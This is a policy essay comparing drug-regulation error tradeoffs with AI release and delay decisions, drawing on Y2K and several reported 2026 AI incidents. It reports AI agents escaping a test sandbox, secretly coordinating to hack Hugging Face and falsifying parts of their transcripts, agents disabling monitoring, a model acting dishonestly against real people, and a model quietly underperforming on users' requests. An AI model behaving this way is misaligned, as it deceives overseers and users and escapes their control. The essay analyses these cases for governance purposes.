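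This model's annual death rate is too high for a short delay. Bostrom uses 2.5 percent because it gives people an average of 40 remaining years of life, but 170,000 deaths a day is 62 million a year, or less than 0.8 percent of the world's population. With a rate of 0.7 percent, the threshold in the middle row drops from 19 percent to about 6 percent. The 2.5 percent rate becomes more realistic over several decades, as the people now alive grow old.

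Two commenters used the lower figure in an online discussion in 2024. Matthew Barnett reasoned that about 0.7 percent of people die each year, so a one-year pause must reduce the risk of catastrophe by at least that much to be worthwhile for people alive today. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, accepted this test and guessed that a pause at the right moment would improve the odds by ten percentage points or more. Barnett put the whole risk at not much above 10 percent and doubted that any policy could reduce it by ten points, though he thought a pause might plausibly meet the 0.7 percent threshold.

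Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as a case for accelerating AI, which he calls abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom's own conclusion is more qualified. He favours moving quickly until superintelligence is possible and then perhaps pausing for months or a few years before using it widely, and he denies that his models support any particular policy. The paper counts only people alive now, and Bostrom wrote in reply to critics that he would not argue this is the correct view. Regulators never have to decide whether to count future generations when they assess a drug, but the choice matters greatly for AI because extinction would prevent those generations from existing. In a 2003 paper that did count future people, Bostrom found that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they reduced the risk of extinction.

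The estimate of benefits is also much weaker than it was for beta-blockers. The Norwegian trial had measured how many deaths timolol prevented, but nobody has measured what superintelligence would do for medicine. The figure of 62 million deaths a year is an upper limit that assumes superintelligence would prevent nearly all of them. It also applies to a delay of the whole technology, while most misalignment warnings concern one model. If the developer holds that model back, customers can use another, much as Americans could still get two other vaccines when officials paused Johnson & Johnson's.

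### The case for and against an "FDA for AI"

Opponents of requiring approval for AI models have arguments besides deaths from delay. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* contrasts the 10 to 15 years it takes to develop a drug with AI models that often last only 10 to 15 months. The comparison exaggerates, because most of a drug's development time goes on research and trials. But even the FDA's usual review of 6 to 10 months would take up at least 40 percent of such a model's life. The essay also argues that large companies can afford the paperwork and small ones can't, and that requiring approval for software that produces speech may violate the First Amendment. It prefers voluntary testing, common standards and early access for people who defend computer networks. Its claim that beta-blocker delays caused thousands of deaths each year is less certain than it sounds.

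In *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, Maxwell Tabarrok (2024), not to be confused with the economist Alex Tabarrok, objects to government control itself. He expects officials to show omission bias and to protect small, well-organised groups at everyone else's expense. One reader asked why anyone should then trust companies, which care about the next quarter's profit. Tabarrok replied that owners do care about the future, because it affects what they can sell their property for today. A farmer about to retire won't ruin the soil, since that would lower the price of the farm. This argument works for harm that reduces the company's own value. But a company cannot lose more than it is worth, so its share price gives it no reason to distinguish between a disaster that bankrupts it and one that also kills a million strangers.

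The Cato Institute also considers FDA-style approval undesirable for AI, but judged the US government's improvised approach in 2026 worse in some ways. An approval agency has to give technical reasons, allow appeals and answer to Congress. The institute wants Congress to pass a law that sets clear criteria and covers only significant risks.

Supporters of requiring approval can point to how a regulator's veto changes companies' behaviour. Carpenter and Ezell explain that drug companies run more tests than they otherwise would and follow the regulator's standards, because they will need its approval for their next product too. Kokotajlo, in his reply to Tabarrok, argued that people who want to regulate AI already know regulation often goes wrong but believe having none would be worse. He wanted specific measures, including at a minimum that developers disclose what their internal systems can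 do and publish their reasons for thinking them safe. Richard Ngo, another participant, thought the strictest proposals might cause a catastrophe, either by concentrating power or because governments might be worse than companies at making AI safe.

### Thinking the FDA too cautious and AI developers too lax

Someone applying the rule for drugs could consistently approve a pancreatic cancer drug that is 80 percent likely to be useless and hold back an AI system that is 2 percent likely to cause an irreversible disaster. The drug's harms fall on patients who have little to lose, and doctors can stop prescribing it. A drug company must also prove its case before selling anything, while most AI developers need not, so moving both industries towards the middle would mean less caution for drugs and more for AI. Salib (2025) takes a similar position within AI policy in *For AI Safety Regulation,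 a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many*. He is sceptical of AI regulation in general but supports rules aimed at catastrophes, and he is puzzled by writers who say they agree and then oppose the actual bills.

Someone's views on drug regulation and AI are inconsistent if they count victims differently in the two cases. A person who counts the unknown patients who died waiting for beta-blockers must also count those who would die waiting for a cure that AI could have found. Likewise, an FDA critic who accepts statistical deaths as real can't dismiss the risk from AI just because nobody can name a victim.

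If officials' incentives explain the FDA's caution, an AI regulator might behave no better. Tabarrok, who has called for major reform of the FDA, distrusts regulators in both fields. That gives him a reason to doubt that a new agency would choose the right threshold, but it is not evidence that AI developers have already chosen it.

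## Which errors stay hidden when an AI warning is heeded or ignored

The FDA's critics asked who learns about each kind of error. For a misalignment warning, the answer depends on who decides whether to act on it, because a regulator, a company's executives and one of its researchers see different harms.

Heeding a false alarm harms the developer, which notices at once that it is losing revenue and perhaps its lead over rivals. It also harms people who would have benefited from the system. Customers notice when a product they already use disappears. But if a company never releases a model, nobody can tell which illnesses it would have helped to cure, and the people who had them are as hard to identify as the heart attack patients who went without a beta-blocker.

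A missed case of misalignment can harm users and other people, and whether they find out depends on what the system does. If an AI agent breaks into a company's computers, the company may be able to trace the break-in from its logs. But most people won't suspect anything if a system gives thousands of them slightly worse medical advice.

### The regulator, the executives and the safety researcher

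Suppose a government official can veto the release of an AI model. If she allows the release despite a warning and the model causes a public incident, legislators will find the warning in the file and ask why she ignored it. If she stops a safe model, nobody can prove that it was safe. The Friedmans made this argument about the FDA, and it implies that she will act on weak warnings.

The prediction is weaker for a regulator without a veto. The FDA can keep a drug off the market by doing nothing, but most AI regulators would have to act to stop a model, so omission bias would push them towards leaving it alone. The developer would also complain loudly, as drug companies did when they pressed European regulators to speed up.

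Executives are in nearly the opposite position. If they pause a launch, they see the delay and the customers who leave for a rival. If the pause prevents a disaster, they don't see that benefit, and it doesn't appear in the accounts. They would therefore tend to demand strong warnings before pausing.

Executives might carry on even if they saw the danger clearly. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) models two developers racing to build AI that matches human abilities, where a catastrophe would ruin both of them whoever caused it. In a simplified version, let V be the prize for deploying first, D the harm of a catastrophe to each developer, and p the probability of a catastrophe.

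- A developer that deploys first can expect (1 − p) × V − p × D.
- A developer that waits while its rival deploys can expect −p × D.

The difference is (1 − p) × V, which does not depend on D, so deploying first is better for the developer no matter how bad the catastrophe would be.

The result depends on the rival going ahead anyway and being no safer. If the rival would also wait, pausing avoids the catastrophe and D matters again. Tan contrasts this with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon of the period before a race begins, in which both sides can stably hold back if the harm from misalignment is greater than the advantage of being first.

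Developers do sometimes act on weak evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review guided by experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, reports that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. The companies still released those models, so a false alarm would have done them relatively little harm. Executives have more reason to resist a warning that requires them to give up a launch.

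According to *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026), the leading developers' policies contain firm commitments to halt or withhold a model that lacks the required safeguards, and name who decides. A written commitment makes it easier to blame someone for a miss, much as review deadlines made the FDA's delays easy to count. But companies define the triggers themselves, one type of hazard at a time, so some dangers meet no trigger. The paper's examples include a model that copies itself out of the company's control but then fails to improve itself. Executives who did not want to pause could say that no trigger applied.

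A safety researcher inside the company usually cannot stop a release, and decides only whether to raise a warning and how hard to press it. The researcher has reason to keep quiet, because colleagues will know who delayed their launch, and because heeding a correct warning prevents the disaster that would have proved it right. But finding danger is the researcher's job, and a written warning protects its author if the company ignores it and something goes wrong. Researchers will therefore probably file many warnings but press few of them hard.

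Tan notes that several prominent researchers resigned from leading developers in 2024, saying that commercial deadlines were taking precedence over safety. A public resignation makes it harder for a company to claim later that nobody warned it, but it is little evidence of how many other researchers kept their doubts to themselves.

| | A false alarm, as they see it | A miss, as they see it | Likely tendency |
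|---|---|---|---|
| **Regulator with a veto** | A developer's complaint that nobody can prove | A public incident, with the warning on file | Acts on weak warnings |
| **Developer's executives** | Lost revenue and a lost lead, at once | A possible disaster later, mostly borne by others | Demand strong warnings |
| **Safety researcher** | Angry colleagues and less credibility next time | Blame for having stayed silent, or proof of having been right | Records many warnings, presses few |

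These tendencies are predictions from incentives, and an individual may resist them.

### The effect of a tenfold distortion

Suppose a miss does 99 times as much harm as a false alarm. The decision-maker should then hold the system back when the chance of danger is above 1 percent (1 ÷ 100), by the formula for drug approval. Now suppose the regulator counts only a tenth of the harm from a false alarm, while the executives count only a tenth of the harm from a miss.

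| Decision-maker | False alarm counts as | Miss counts as | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No distortion** | 1 | 99 | 1% |
| **Regulator** | 0.1 | 99 | About 0.1% |
| **Executives** | 1 | 9.9 | About 9% |

If a warning implies a 5 percent chance of danger, holding the system back does an expected harm of 0.95 (a 95 percent chance of a harm of 1), and carrying on does 4.95 (a 5 percent chance of a harm of 99). The regulator would rightly stop the system, but the executives would carry on, which does about five times as much expected harm.

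If the chance is only 0.5 percent, the expected harm is 0.995 from holding back and 0.495 from carrying on. In this case the executives are right to carry on, and the regulator would cause about twice as much expected harm by stopping the system.

The two distortions are equally large, but the executives' can do more damage. Their worst mistake is to carry on just below their 9 percent threshold, which adds about 8.2 units of expected harm, where one unit is the harm of a false alarm. The regulator's worst mistake is to halt just above 0.1 percent, which adds about 0.9. It would take about nine of the regulator's mistakes to do as much harm as one of the executives', which could easily happen if weak warnings are much more common than strong ones. The comparison also depends on the ratio of 99, which would be too high if holding back meant banning the whole technology for years and the danger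 were limited.

### Why false alarms are seldom discovered

People can correct these distortions only if they find out about their mistakes. When a company halts a system and never deploys it, no one finds out whether it was dangerous, so a false alarm leaves the same record as a correct decision. When a company ignores a correct warning, there may be an incident. Someone reviewing the company's decisions later would find some misses and hardly any false alarms, and might conclude that it should have been more cautious even if most of its halts were unnecessary.

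This one-sided feedback can also make people too relaxed. Suppose executives ignore ten separate warnings, each implying a 5 percent chance of disaster. There is about a 60 percent chance that nothing happens (0.95 to the tenth power). The executives would then have apparently good reason to think such warnings worthless, even though, with the ratio of 99, all ten decisions were mistakes.

*Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay* claims that wrongful approvals correct themselves and wrongful delays do not, and concludes that people should watch most carefully for delay. For AI, the same rule would mean guarding mainly against false alarms. But the rule assumes that society can survive ignoring a real warning and learn from the mistake.

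The FDA's critics had another way to detect hidden errors, since they could compare the United States with Britain. Several things could play that part for AI:

- a rival that received a similar warning about a similar model and released it anyway
- a country that allowed a system another country had stopped
- a limited release, in which a developer gives the model to some customers and not others and compares what happens

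The comparisons available for AI are poorer than the one Britain provided for drugs. Propranolol was the same molecule in Britain and the United States, but two AI models may fail the same test for different reasons. A limited release can reveal common problems, though probably not a rare disaster. Comparing countries also works only while the harm stays local. Propranolol's side effects were confined to the British patients who took it, whereas an AI system that escaped its developer's control could harm people in countries that had banned it.

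Researchers could instead produce evidence in a controlled setting. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) asks how to stage scenarios that would convince people of a danger without causing it. It also notes that evidence that persuades some people does not persuade others, and asks which warnings would matter to decision-makers.

Developers may also destroy the evidence they have. *Will there be warning shots?*, an online discussion from *If Anyone Builds It*, criticises developers for responding to unexpected behaviour by retraining a model until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out exactly what went wrong. If they don't keep and study the original model, they will never know whether it was dangerous.

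### The year 2000 problem

Even a good comparison may not settle whether a warning was a false alarm. Programmers had long saved computer memory by storing years as two digits, so on 1 January 2000 a machine might treat "00" as 1900. In the late 1990s governments and companies feared that power, banking and air traffic systems would all fail at once. They spent an estimated $300 to $500 billion worldwide checking, repairing and replacing their systems, according to *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, a lecture by a software engineer (Thomas, 2017). When the day came, hundreds of faults were reported, but there was no serious disruption.

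A quiet New Year was what people would expect if the repairs had worked, and also if there had been little to repair.

The United States had spent about $100 billion on Y2K preparations. In *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem judged the money well spent because the evidence in 1998 and early 1999 had made the risk of doing less look too great. Like the defence of Frances Kelsey's refusal to approve thalidomide, this argument judges the decision by what people knew at the time. But the committee also recorded that some of the evidence was badly wrong. Forecasters had expected 2 to 3 percent of the chips built into machinery to fail, but by the end of 1999, tests pointed to 0.001 percent, at least 2,000 times lower.

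The economist John Quiggin, who had doubted the danger of the Y2K bug beforehand, concluded in *The Y2K scare* (Quiggin, 2005) that organisations had wasted most of the money they spent specifically on it. His comparison group was Italy, whose official Y2K body first met in February 1999. A British task force advised travellers to avoid the country around the New Year, yet little went wrong there. The same was true of Eastern Europe, which had almost ignored the problem, and of small businesses and schools that had made few repairs.

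Quiggin also argued that people could have known this in advance. The consultancy Gartner had estimated that 35 percent of the failures would occur during 1999, when many organisations began their 2000 financial year, but no critical systems were reported to have failed that year. By his reasoning, about twice as many failures in 2000 would still include no critical ones. He thought organisations should have repaired their critical systems thoroughly and fixed the rest only if they broke.

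Thomas, who had led international consulting on the Y2K problem at the accounting firm Deloitte, thought the repairs had prevented real failures. When engineers at a Swedish nuclear plant set its computers forward to 1 January 2000 as a test, the computers shut down the reactor. About a tenth of Visa's card machines could not handle cards that expired after 1999. In his view, countries that started early rescued those that started late. By the time the late ones began, suppliers had corrected their products, and new software tools had cut the price of repairs from a dollar or two per line of code to a few pennies.

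Italy also spent money on the problem, so it doesn't show what would have happened with no effort. Thomas reproduces an international coordinating body's figures, which put Italy's spending in 1999 at $2.5 billion, or $97 per telephone line, with lines serving as a rough measure of how many computers a country had. The United States spent $195 per line that year. If these figures are right, Italy shows that half the American effort was enough, which is a much weaker claim than that no effort was needed. Quiggin answered the point about late starters by arguing that if Italy could rely on other countries' work, Australia could have done the same. But not every country could have done this, because somebody had to do the work first.

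Thomas and Quiggin disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Thomas accepts that consultants and others exaggerated the threat to some extent, and Quiggin accepts that critical systems needed attention. The open question is how much of the money went to systems that could have waited, and hardly anyone tried to answer it. Australia spent an estimated A$12 billion but published a 17-page report that did not analyse costs and benefits. Companies and governments had no incentive to disclose faults, according to the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, and 32 countries reported none to the official international website although news services had found many. Looking back after 25 years, Quiggin wrote in *Y2K* that sceptics like him had received "vindication, but no credit", and that both sides had claimed victory and hardly anyone had changed their mind.

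Fear of blame helps explain the spending. A manager who advised waiting would gain little from being right, but could be sued if any system failed. Repairing everything was safe, because a quiet New Year could always be credited to the repairs. Quiggin points out that nobody was sued for overspending.

Many of these cautious decision-makers were companies. In *A precautionary tale*, Phillimore and Davison (2002) found it surprising that the corporations and governments behind the repairs routinely opposed precautions against environmental dangers such as global warming. One likely reason is that a computer failure would have struck a company's own systems on a known date, while its emissions mostly harm others. By the same logic, we should expect an AI developer to respond faster to a warning that its model might leak the company's secrets than to a warning that the model might harm strangers.

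### Three kinds of miss

The predictions about regulators and executives also depend on what kind of harm follows an ignored warning. It may be an incident that investigators can trace, a slow harm with no clear cause, or a catastrophe so severe that nobody could assign blame afterward.

| Kind of miss | Closest drug case | Effect of blame on a regulator |
|---|---|---|
| **Traceable incident** | Thalidomide | Too cautious |
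| **Slow harm with no clear cause** | Vioxx | Too lax |
| **Catastrophe that ends accountability** | None | Too lax, unless something other than blame motivates the regulator |

The drug precedent applies best to traceable incidents. If an AI agent shuts down a hospital's computers and investigators identify it from the logs, a regulator who had ignored a warning about that agent would be in the position the Friedmans described. The developer would also face lawsuits and lose customers, so its executives would have more reason than usual to take such warnings seriously.

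People who hope that an incident of this kind will lead to stricter rules call it a "warning shot". *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a 2026 essay that favours halting the development of more advanced AI, argues that most warning shots would not bring about a halt. The event would have to come early enough, happen suddenly, shock people and be clearly due to AI. It would also have to turn people against further development. After a cyberattack, for example, companies could argue that defenders need more AI. The Option Space, a newsletter that compared past disasters, found that international cooperation seemed to depend on preparations made before the crisis. American drug law fits that pattern, since Congress already had a bill available when the sulfanilamide deaths occurred.

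Slow harm is harder to blame on anyone. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* describes a hypothetical AI system that controls intensive care equipment and causes several thousand deaths. The essay predicts that people would be confused, misplace the blame or accept the deaths as normal. Many intensive care patients die anyway, so the extra deaths could be as hard to notice as the heart attacks from Vioxx.

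From January 2000, the year 2000 problem caused software in nine British hospitals to miscalculate the ages of pregnant women, and more than 150 of them received wrong results from tests for Down's syndrome. Some who were at high risk were told that they needed no further tests. Thomas recounts that the fault was discovered only when a health visitor in Yorkshire noticed how many babies were being born with the condition. Organisations around the world had just spent years looking for this sort of error.

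A sudden disaster can also be hard to trace. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* points out that if someone used AI to design a virus, investigators might not be able to establish that it was artificial, since they still dispute the origin of COVID-19. The AI developer might have deleted the relevant conversations or prefer not to reveal them. Humans could also lose control of AI gradually and then suddenly, without an obvious alarm at the start, as the *Q&A* (2026) from the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, expects.

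Regulators and executives would both tend to undercount such harms. One remedy is to collect incident reports, and Carpenter and Ezell mention that a US government advisory committee on AI has called for a reporting system modelled on the FDA's. But individual reports are better at revealing unusual new harms than at revealing a rise in common ones. It took trials with a comparison group to expose the danger of Vioxx, so regulators would also need studies that compare people who use an AI system with similar people who don't.

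Waiting for such studies also carries risks. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue that a very high standard of evidence leads governments to neglect some risks systematically, and that calls for more evidence helped to delay action on tobacco in the 1960s and fossil fuels in the 1980s. They want the first AI rules to make it easier to identify and study risks. Bengio and colleagues call this problem an "evidence dilemma", because waiting can leave people unprotected while acting early can entrench measures that don't work. The year 2000 problem shows how useless measures could become entrenched, since they look successful if the danger never appears. Rules that produce evidence avoid much of the dilemma, at least for harms that build up slowly enough to study.

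No drug disaster has destroyed the institutions that would assign blame for it, as an AI catastrophe could. Legislators, courts and newspapers all survived Vioxx and thalidomide. An official who worried only about future hearings would have no reason to prevent a disaster that left nobody to hold them. The same regulator could therefore stop a harmless chatbot over a minor warning and underreact to a sign of something far worse. If she counted only a tenth of the harm from a catastrophe, her threshold for acting would rise from 1 to 9 percent, the same as the executives'.

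Liability might still influence developers before a failure happens. Tan accepts that no court could collect damages after human extinction, but argues that a developer cannot know in advance whether a failure would be survivable. A developer that would have to pay for survivable failures has a reason to take precautions that also make extinction less likely. This only works if both kinds of failure have the same causes and the developer could pay the damages.

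Officials might also act out of fear for their own lives. *Warning shots*, a 2026 essay, argues that governments need not wait for a disaster and draws a comparison with nuclear weapons, whose power governments understood before anyone had detonated one. In most earlier disasters, politicians were not in danger themselves and could wait. A reader replied that most people change their beliefs about such things only after an emotional shock. Even officials who believed in the danger might not stop, just as the racing developers in Tan's model go ahead despite risking their own ruin. Fear would restrain a government only if it could expect its rivals to stop too.

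## Who was blamed for AI release and delay decisions in 2026

FDA Commissioner Schmidt complained that Congress investigated the agency's approvals but never its refusals. A handful of decisions in 2026 offer a rough check on whether the same is true for AI. In two cases, an organisation went ahead with a risky test. In the others, a company or the US government kept a model from some or all of its users, or put off training one.

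### OpenAI and the break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit flaws in software. The test was supposed to run in an isolated environment, but AI agents got out and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that should have been working separately had worked out how to communicate, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test would be scored.

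OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July. In August, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, the attorneys general of 15 states wrote to tell the company to preserve its records, protect employees who reported dangerous conduct, and stop this kind of testing until it could show the tests were safe. The last demand would put the burden of proof on the developer, as the 1962 amendments did with drug companies.

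On 10 September Josh Hawley, a Republican who chairs a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, opened an investigation. Solender and Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that he gave OpenAI until 1 October to answer 16 questions. He called the company "reckless" for not doing more once its researchers knew that the agents had gone rogue. The Friedmans' argument predicts this accusation after a miss. The same day Chris Van Hollen, a Democratic senator, called on OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they need to assess its models. OpenAI replied that it had investigated extensively and published a detailed report, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026).

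California went further and sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, accused the company of misleading and endangering the public, and he wants a court to make it change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He called the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). He also refused to let the company blame its software, saying that the attack was one of 80 known incidents and that "OpenAI is responsible" (Wells, 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*).

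OpenAI's spokesman objected that the lawsuit singled the company out over a problem that every major AI developer had identified. If that is true, OpenAI's safeguards could still have been inadequate, but the named victim and clear cause in its incident would help explain why it was the company in court.

The cause was clear largely because the agents had left records. METR had more than 70,000 of their messages and files, along with about 1,300 transcripts of what individual agents had done. But the agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7 percent of the transcripts that METR evaluated. Investigators who trace a harm to a drug don't face this problem, because a drug can't alter medical records. If later systems get better at falsifying records, some harms that now look traceable may become untraceable.

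### What blame does to disclosure

METR investigated what the agents did, but not how OpenAI handled the incident. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they wrote that, apart from the removals they noted, it had removed nothing important to their conclusions. A later compromise of OpenAI's own systems was outside the investigation's scope.

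They also worried that a harsh report might discourage AI developers from inviting outsiders in after the next serious incident, and admitted that this affected some of their drafting and editing choices. They stood by their conclusions, but the worry was reasonable, because what a company discloses can be used against it in a lawsuit. Bonta's lawsuit cites OpenAI's own disclosures, including an October report that agents working inside the company had been able to disable monitoring, and a November research paper on how more capable models become harder to supervise.

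Blame can therefore give developers a reason to prevent incidents, but also a reason to keep quiet about warnings that outsiders wouldn't otherwise discover. Which effect is larger probably depends on whether the law requires disclosure. If OpenAI met the attorneys general's demand to protect employees who speak up, it would have less reason to keep quiet, because the warnings would be more likely to come out anyway.

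### A similar test with much less blame

In the same month, the UK AI Security Institute ran the hacking test in which Claude Mythos 5 acted against real people and organisations. The institute and Anthropic each published an account in October, and Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". Neither seems to have faced a lawsuit or legislative investigation over the test.

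In both incidents, an organisation tested a model's hacking skills, gave it some tasks that could not be solved as intended, and failed to keep it inside the exercise. The attack on Hugging Face was larger, involving hundreds of agents over several days, while the British institute reported no real-world harm from its incident. The institute is also a public research body, with no profits for a court to take away.

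The follow-up experiments showed that the British result was still serious evidence of misalignment. An organisation that considered only blame would take it much less seriously than the Hugging Face attack, even though a warning is more useful before anyone has been hurt.

The British test is also the only case here in which a public body went ahead and something went wrong. No US official had to approve OpenAI's July test, so senators and prosecutors had only the company to question. The OpenAI case is good evidence that developers get blamed for traceable harm, but it can't show how an official who had approved the test would have been treated.

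### Mythos Preview and the people who never had it

Three months earlier, Anthropic had voluntarily held back a model. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported on 7 April that the company would not release Claude Mythos Preview to the general public. The company's last public model had found about 500 previously unknown flaws in open-source software, while the new one could find tens of thousands and write the code to exploit them. Anthropic gave it to 12 large American technology companies and about 40 other organisations so they could find and fix flaws in their own systems first.

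Some of those without access to Mythos knew they had been left out. The Decoder, citing reporting by Politico, said that most European cybersecurity agencies had had little contact with Anthropic, while the United Kingdom was already running its own tests. But most of the people whom Anthropic's decision harmed or helped could not connect it to what happened to them. If criminals broke into a hospital that spring through a flaw Mythos could have found, the hospital had no way of knowing that the model could have found it. Nor would a hospital have known if it escaped an attack because criminals didn't have the model.

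This is the 2026 case most like an unapproved drug, because the public had never used the product. On 9 June, only nine weeks after the announcement, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which was said to match the Mythos models but had safeguards against use in cyberattacks.

Complaints about what Fable 5 would not do began almost at once. At first, Anthropic had made it perform worse on some AI research tasks without telling the user. The policy analyst Dean Ball called this "shockingly hostile", according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article on the release. Fortune (2026) quoted another critic who thought that concentrating such abilities in a few hands slowed scientific progress, though it also quoted admirers of the model. Anthropic soon changed the policy so that the model would either refuse such requests or pass them to a less capable model, and tell the user in both cases.

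The new policy kept the restriction but made it visible to each person it affected. Kazman had wanted to make drug delay visible too, but visibility is much easier to achieve with software because the developer knows exactly which requests it refused. A notice still doesn't show whether the refusal was right, because the developer can't distinguish most harmless requests from harmful ones with certainty.

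### Nineteen days without Fable 5

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary government testing of the most advanced models. The order's text ruled out reading it as a licensing system, according to the Cato Institute. Ten days later the Commerce Department acted much more forcefully, using export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreigner access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

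Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains why the order also cut off Americans' access to both models. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees, and the company saw no way to comply except by shutting the models down for everyone. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. and did not give detailed reasons. Anthropic believed the government had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. The company had seen a demonstration that found a few minor, already known flaws, and said other public models could find them too.

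It objected that a narrow weakness of this kind should not be enough to recall a product "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". It argued that no developer could release a new model under that standard. It accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a clear process set by law.

Over the weekend Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's head of security, organised an open letter asking the government to lift the order. According to SC Media, 126 people soon signed it, including 21 chief executives. The signatories wrote that models like Mythos were "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding flaws, and that defenders needed these models to keep ahead of attackers.

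One critic of the letter, the security entrepreneur Zack Korman, said that its statements contradicted each other. They are at least in tension. The best argument that the order was unnecessary is that GPT-5.5 and other models on sale could do the same work as Fable, but if so, the order also did little harm, because defenders could use those models instead. If Fable was much better, its absence did more harm, but a way round its safeguards was also more dangerous.

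Six days after the order, two Democratic and two Republican members of the House wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. In their letter, published in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), they asked what "standards, criteria, and evidentiary thresholds" the department had used, whether rival models had the same abilities, and whether officials had first asked Anthropic to fix the problem voluntarily. The answers would help show whether the halt was a false alarm. The members also asked who in the administration would decide when to restore access. Officials whose role is unclear have less reason to fear blame for a harmful release or a needless delay than the FDA supervisor who would not sign the approval of Miller's insulin.

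On 30 June Anthropic announced that the department had lifted the controls, in a notice reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2026). The company began restoring access the next day, 19 days after the order, and by then had added guardrails to deal with the weakness. Supporters of the order could say it had made the model safer, and opponents could say the government had shut down a popular product over a minor fault. As with the year 2000 repairs, a lack of attacks afterwards would fit both accounts.

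### Complaints that led to plans for a regulator

OpenAI also had a dispute with the government that summer. At the White House's request, it made major changes to its newest model, Sol, before release. Both companies protested that the government's demands were excessive for the risks, according to PYMNTS's *White House Weighs Regulator to Police AI Models* (2026), which summarised a Bloomberg report of 17 July. By then the White House was considering a new AI regulator that would answer to the Securities and Exchange Commission, as the body that polices American stockbrokers does.

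Bloomberg's sources said the plan was meant to satisfy both technology companies that found the government inconsistent and Wall Street firms that wanted more protection from AI-assisted hacking. So the complaints had an effect, though not the one an opponent of regulation would have wanted. Companies that have just lost sales or access to a product may want predictable rules more than no rules.

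Predictable rules were slow to arrive. On 10 September CBS News reported that the White House had finished its voluntary testing framework in August but had still not published it. Developers and congressional committees can't tell whether officials have departed from a framework they haven't seen.

The Cato Institute argues that the June order turned the voluntary tests into a disguised licence, because companies that skip them can expect retaliation. Anthropic's experience doesn't fit that description well. The company says it spent weeks before the launch testing Fable's safeguards with the US government and the British institute. If so, taking part in the tests offered a developer little protection.

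Voluntary testing also gives officials another reason to leave a model alone. An official who does nothing has approved nothing that a committee could investigate, and only an order to stop leaves a record of a decision. The Commerce Department may have acted anyway partly because an outside company had reported a weakness in a particular model, and ignoring it would have been hard to defend later.

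### Anthropic's delay and its share price

The last case is a voluntary delay. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in an essay that the company would put off training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said no particular incident had prompted the decision, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). Anthropic also paused general releases of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. In the same essay, Amodei asked for laws that would require outside testing and block models whose safeguards were too weak for their abilities. He still thought that stopping AI development altogether was neither possible nor desirable.

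Anthropic's investors do not appear to have minded when it paused the release of its next AI model, although executives ought to dread this kind of decision. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company's shares rose on the news, when it had been on the stock market for only 11 days. One day's share price is weak evidence, because investors may have been responding to something else in the announcement or may have expected a longer delay. The pressure Nolan describes came from people who work on AI safety, formerly Anthropic's closest allies, who had become increasingly critical of the company.

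The delay may also have been too small to hurt. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group that publishes scenarios of AI development, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5 to 7 percent of the six weeks. The estimate comes from a model of the future, so it can't be checked the way a drug's launch date can. But if it is roughly right, we can learn little from the case about how shareholders or customers would react to a delay long enough to matter.

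Anthropic's customers had little to complain about either, because Anthropic had not yet trained the model and was still selling its existing ones.

### Whether anyone investigates a refusal

| Decision | Who could tell that it affected them | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI runs its July test** | Hugging Face | Letters from 15 states and two senators, a Senate investigation, a lawsuit by California |
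| **The UK institute runs its July test** | People and organisations the model acted against | Reports by the institute and Anthropic |
| **Anthropic withholds Mythos Preview** | Agencies and companies outside the chosen group | Press reports that European agencies had been left out |
| **The Commerce Department blocks Fable 5 and Mythos 5** | Anthropic and its customers | An open letter, questions from Congress, plans for a regulator |
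| **Anthropic delays its next model** | Hardly anyone so far | A rise in its share price |

Schmidt's remark does not hold for the June order. Within a week, members of Congress demanded the evidence for a refusal, whereas Hawley's investigation of OpenAI began seven weeks after the company announced the break-in. The people who lost Fable 5 had used the model and knew the day it disappeared, and some were executives with easy access to the press. They resembled AIDS patients in the 1980s, or the drug companies that pressed European regulators to hurry, rather than the heart attack patients who went without a beta-blocker.

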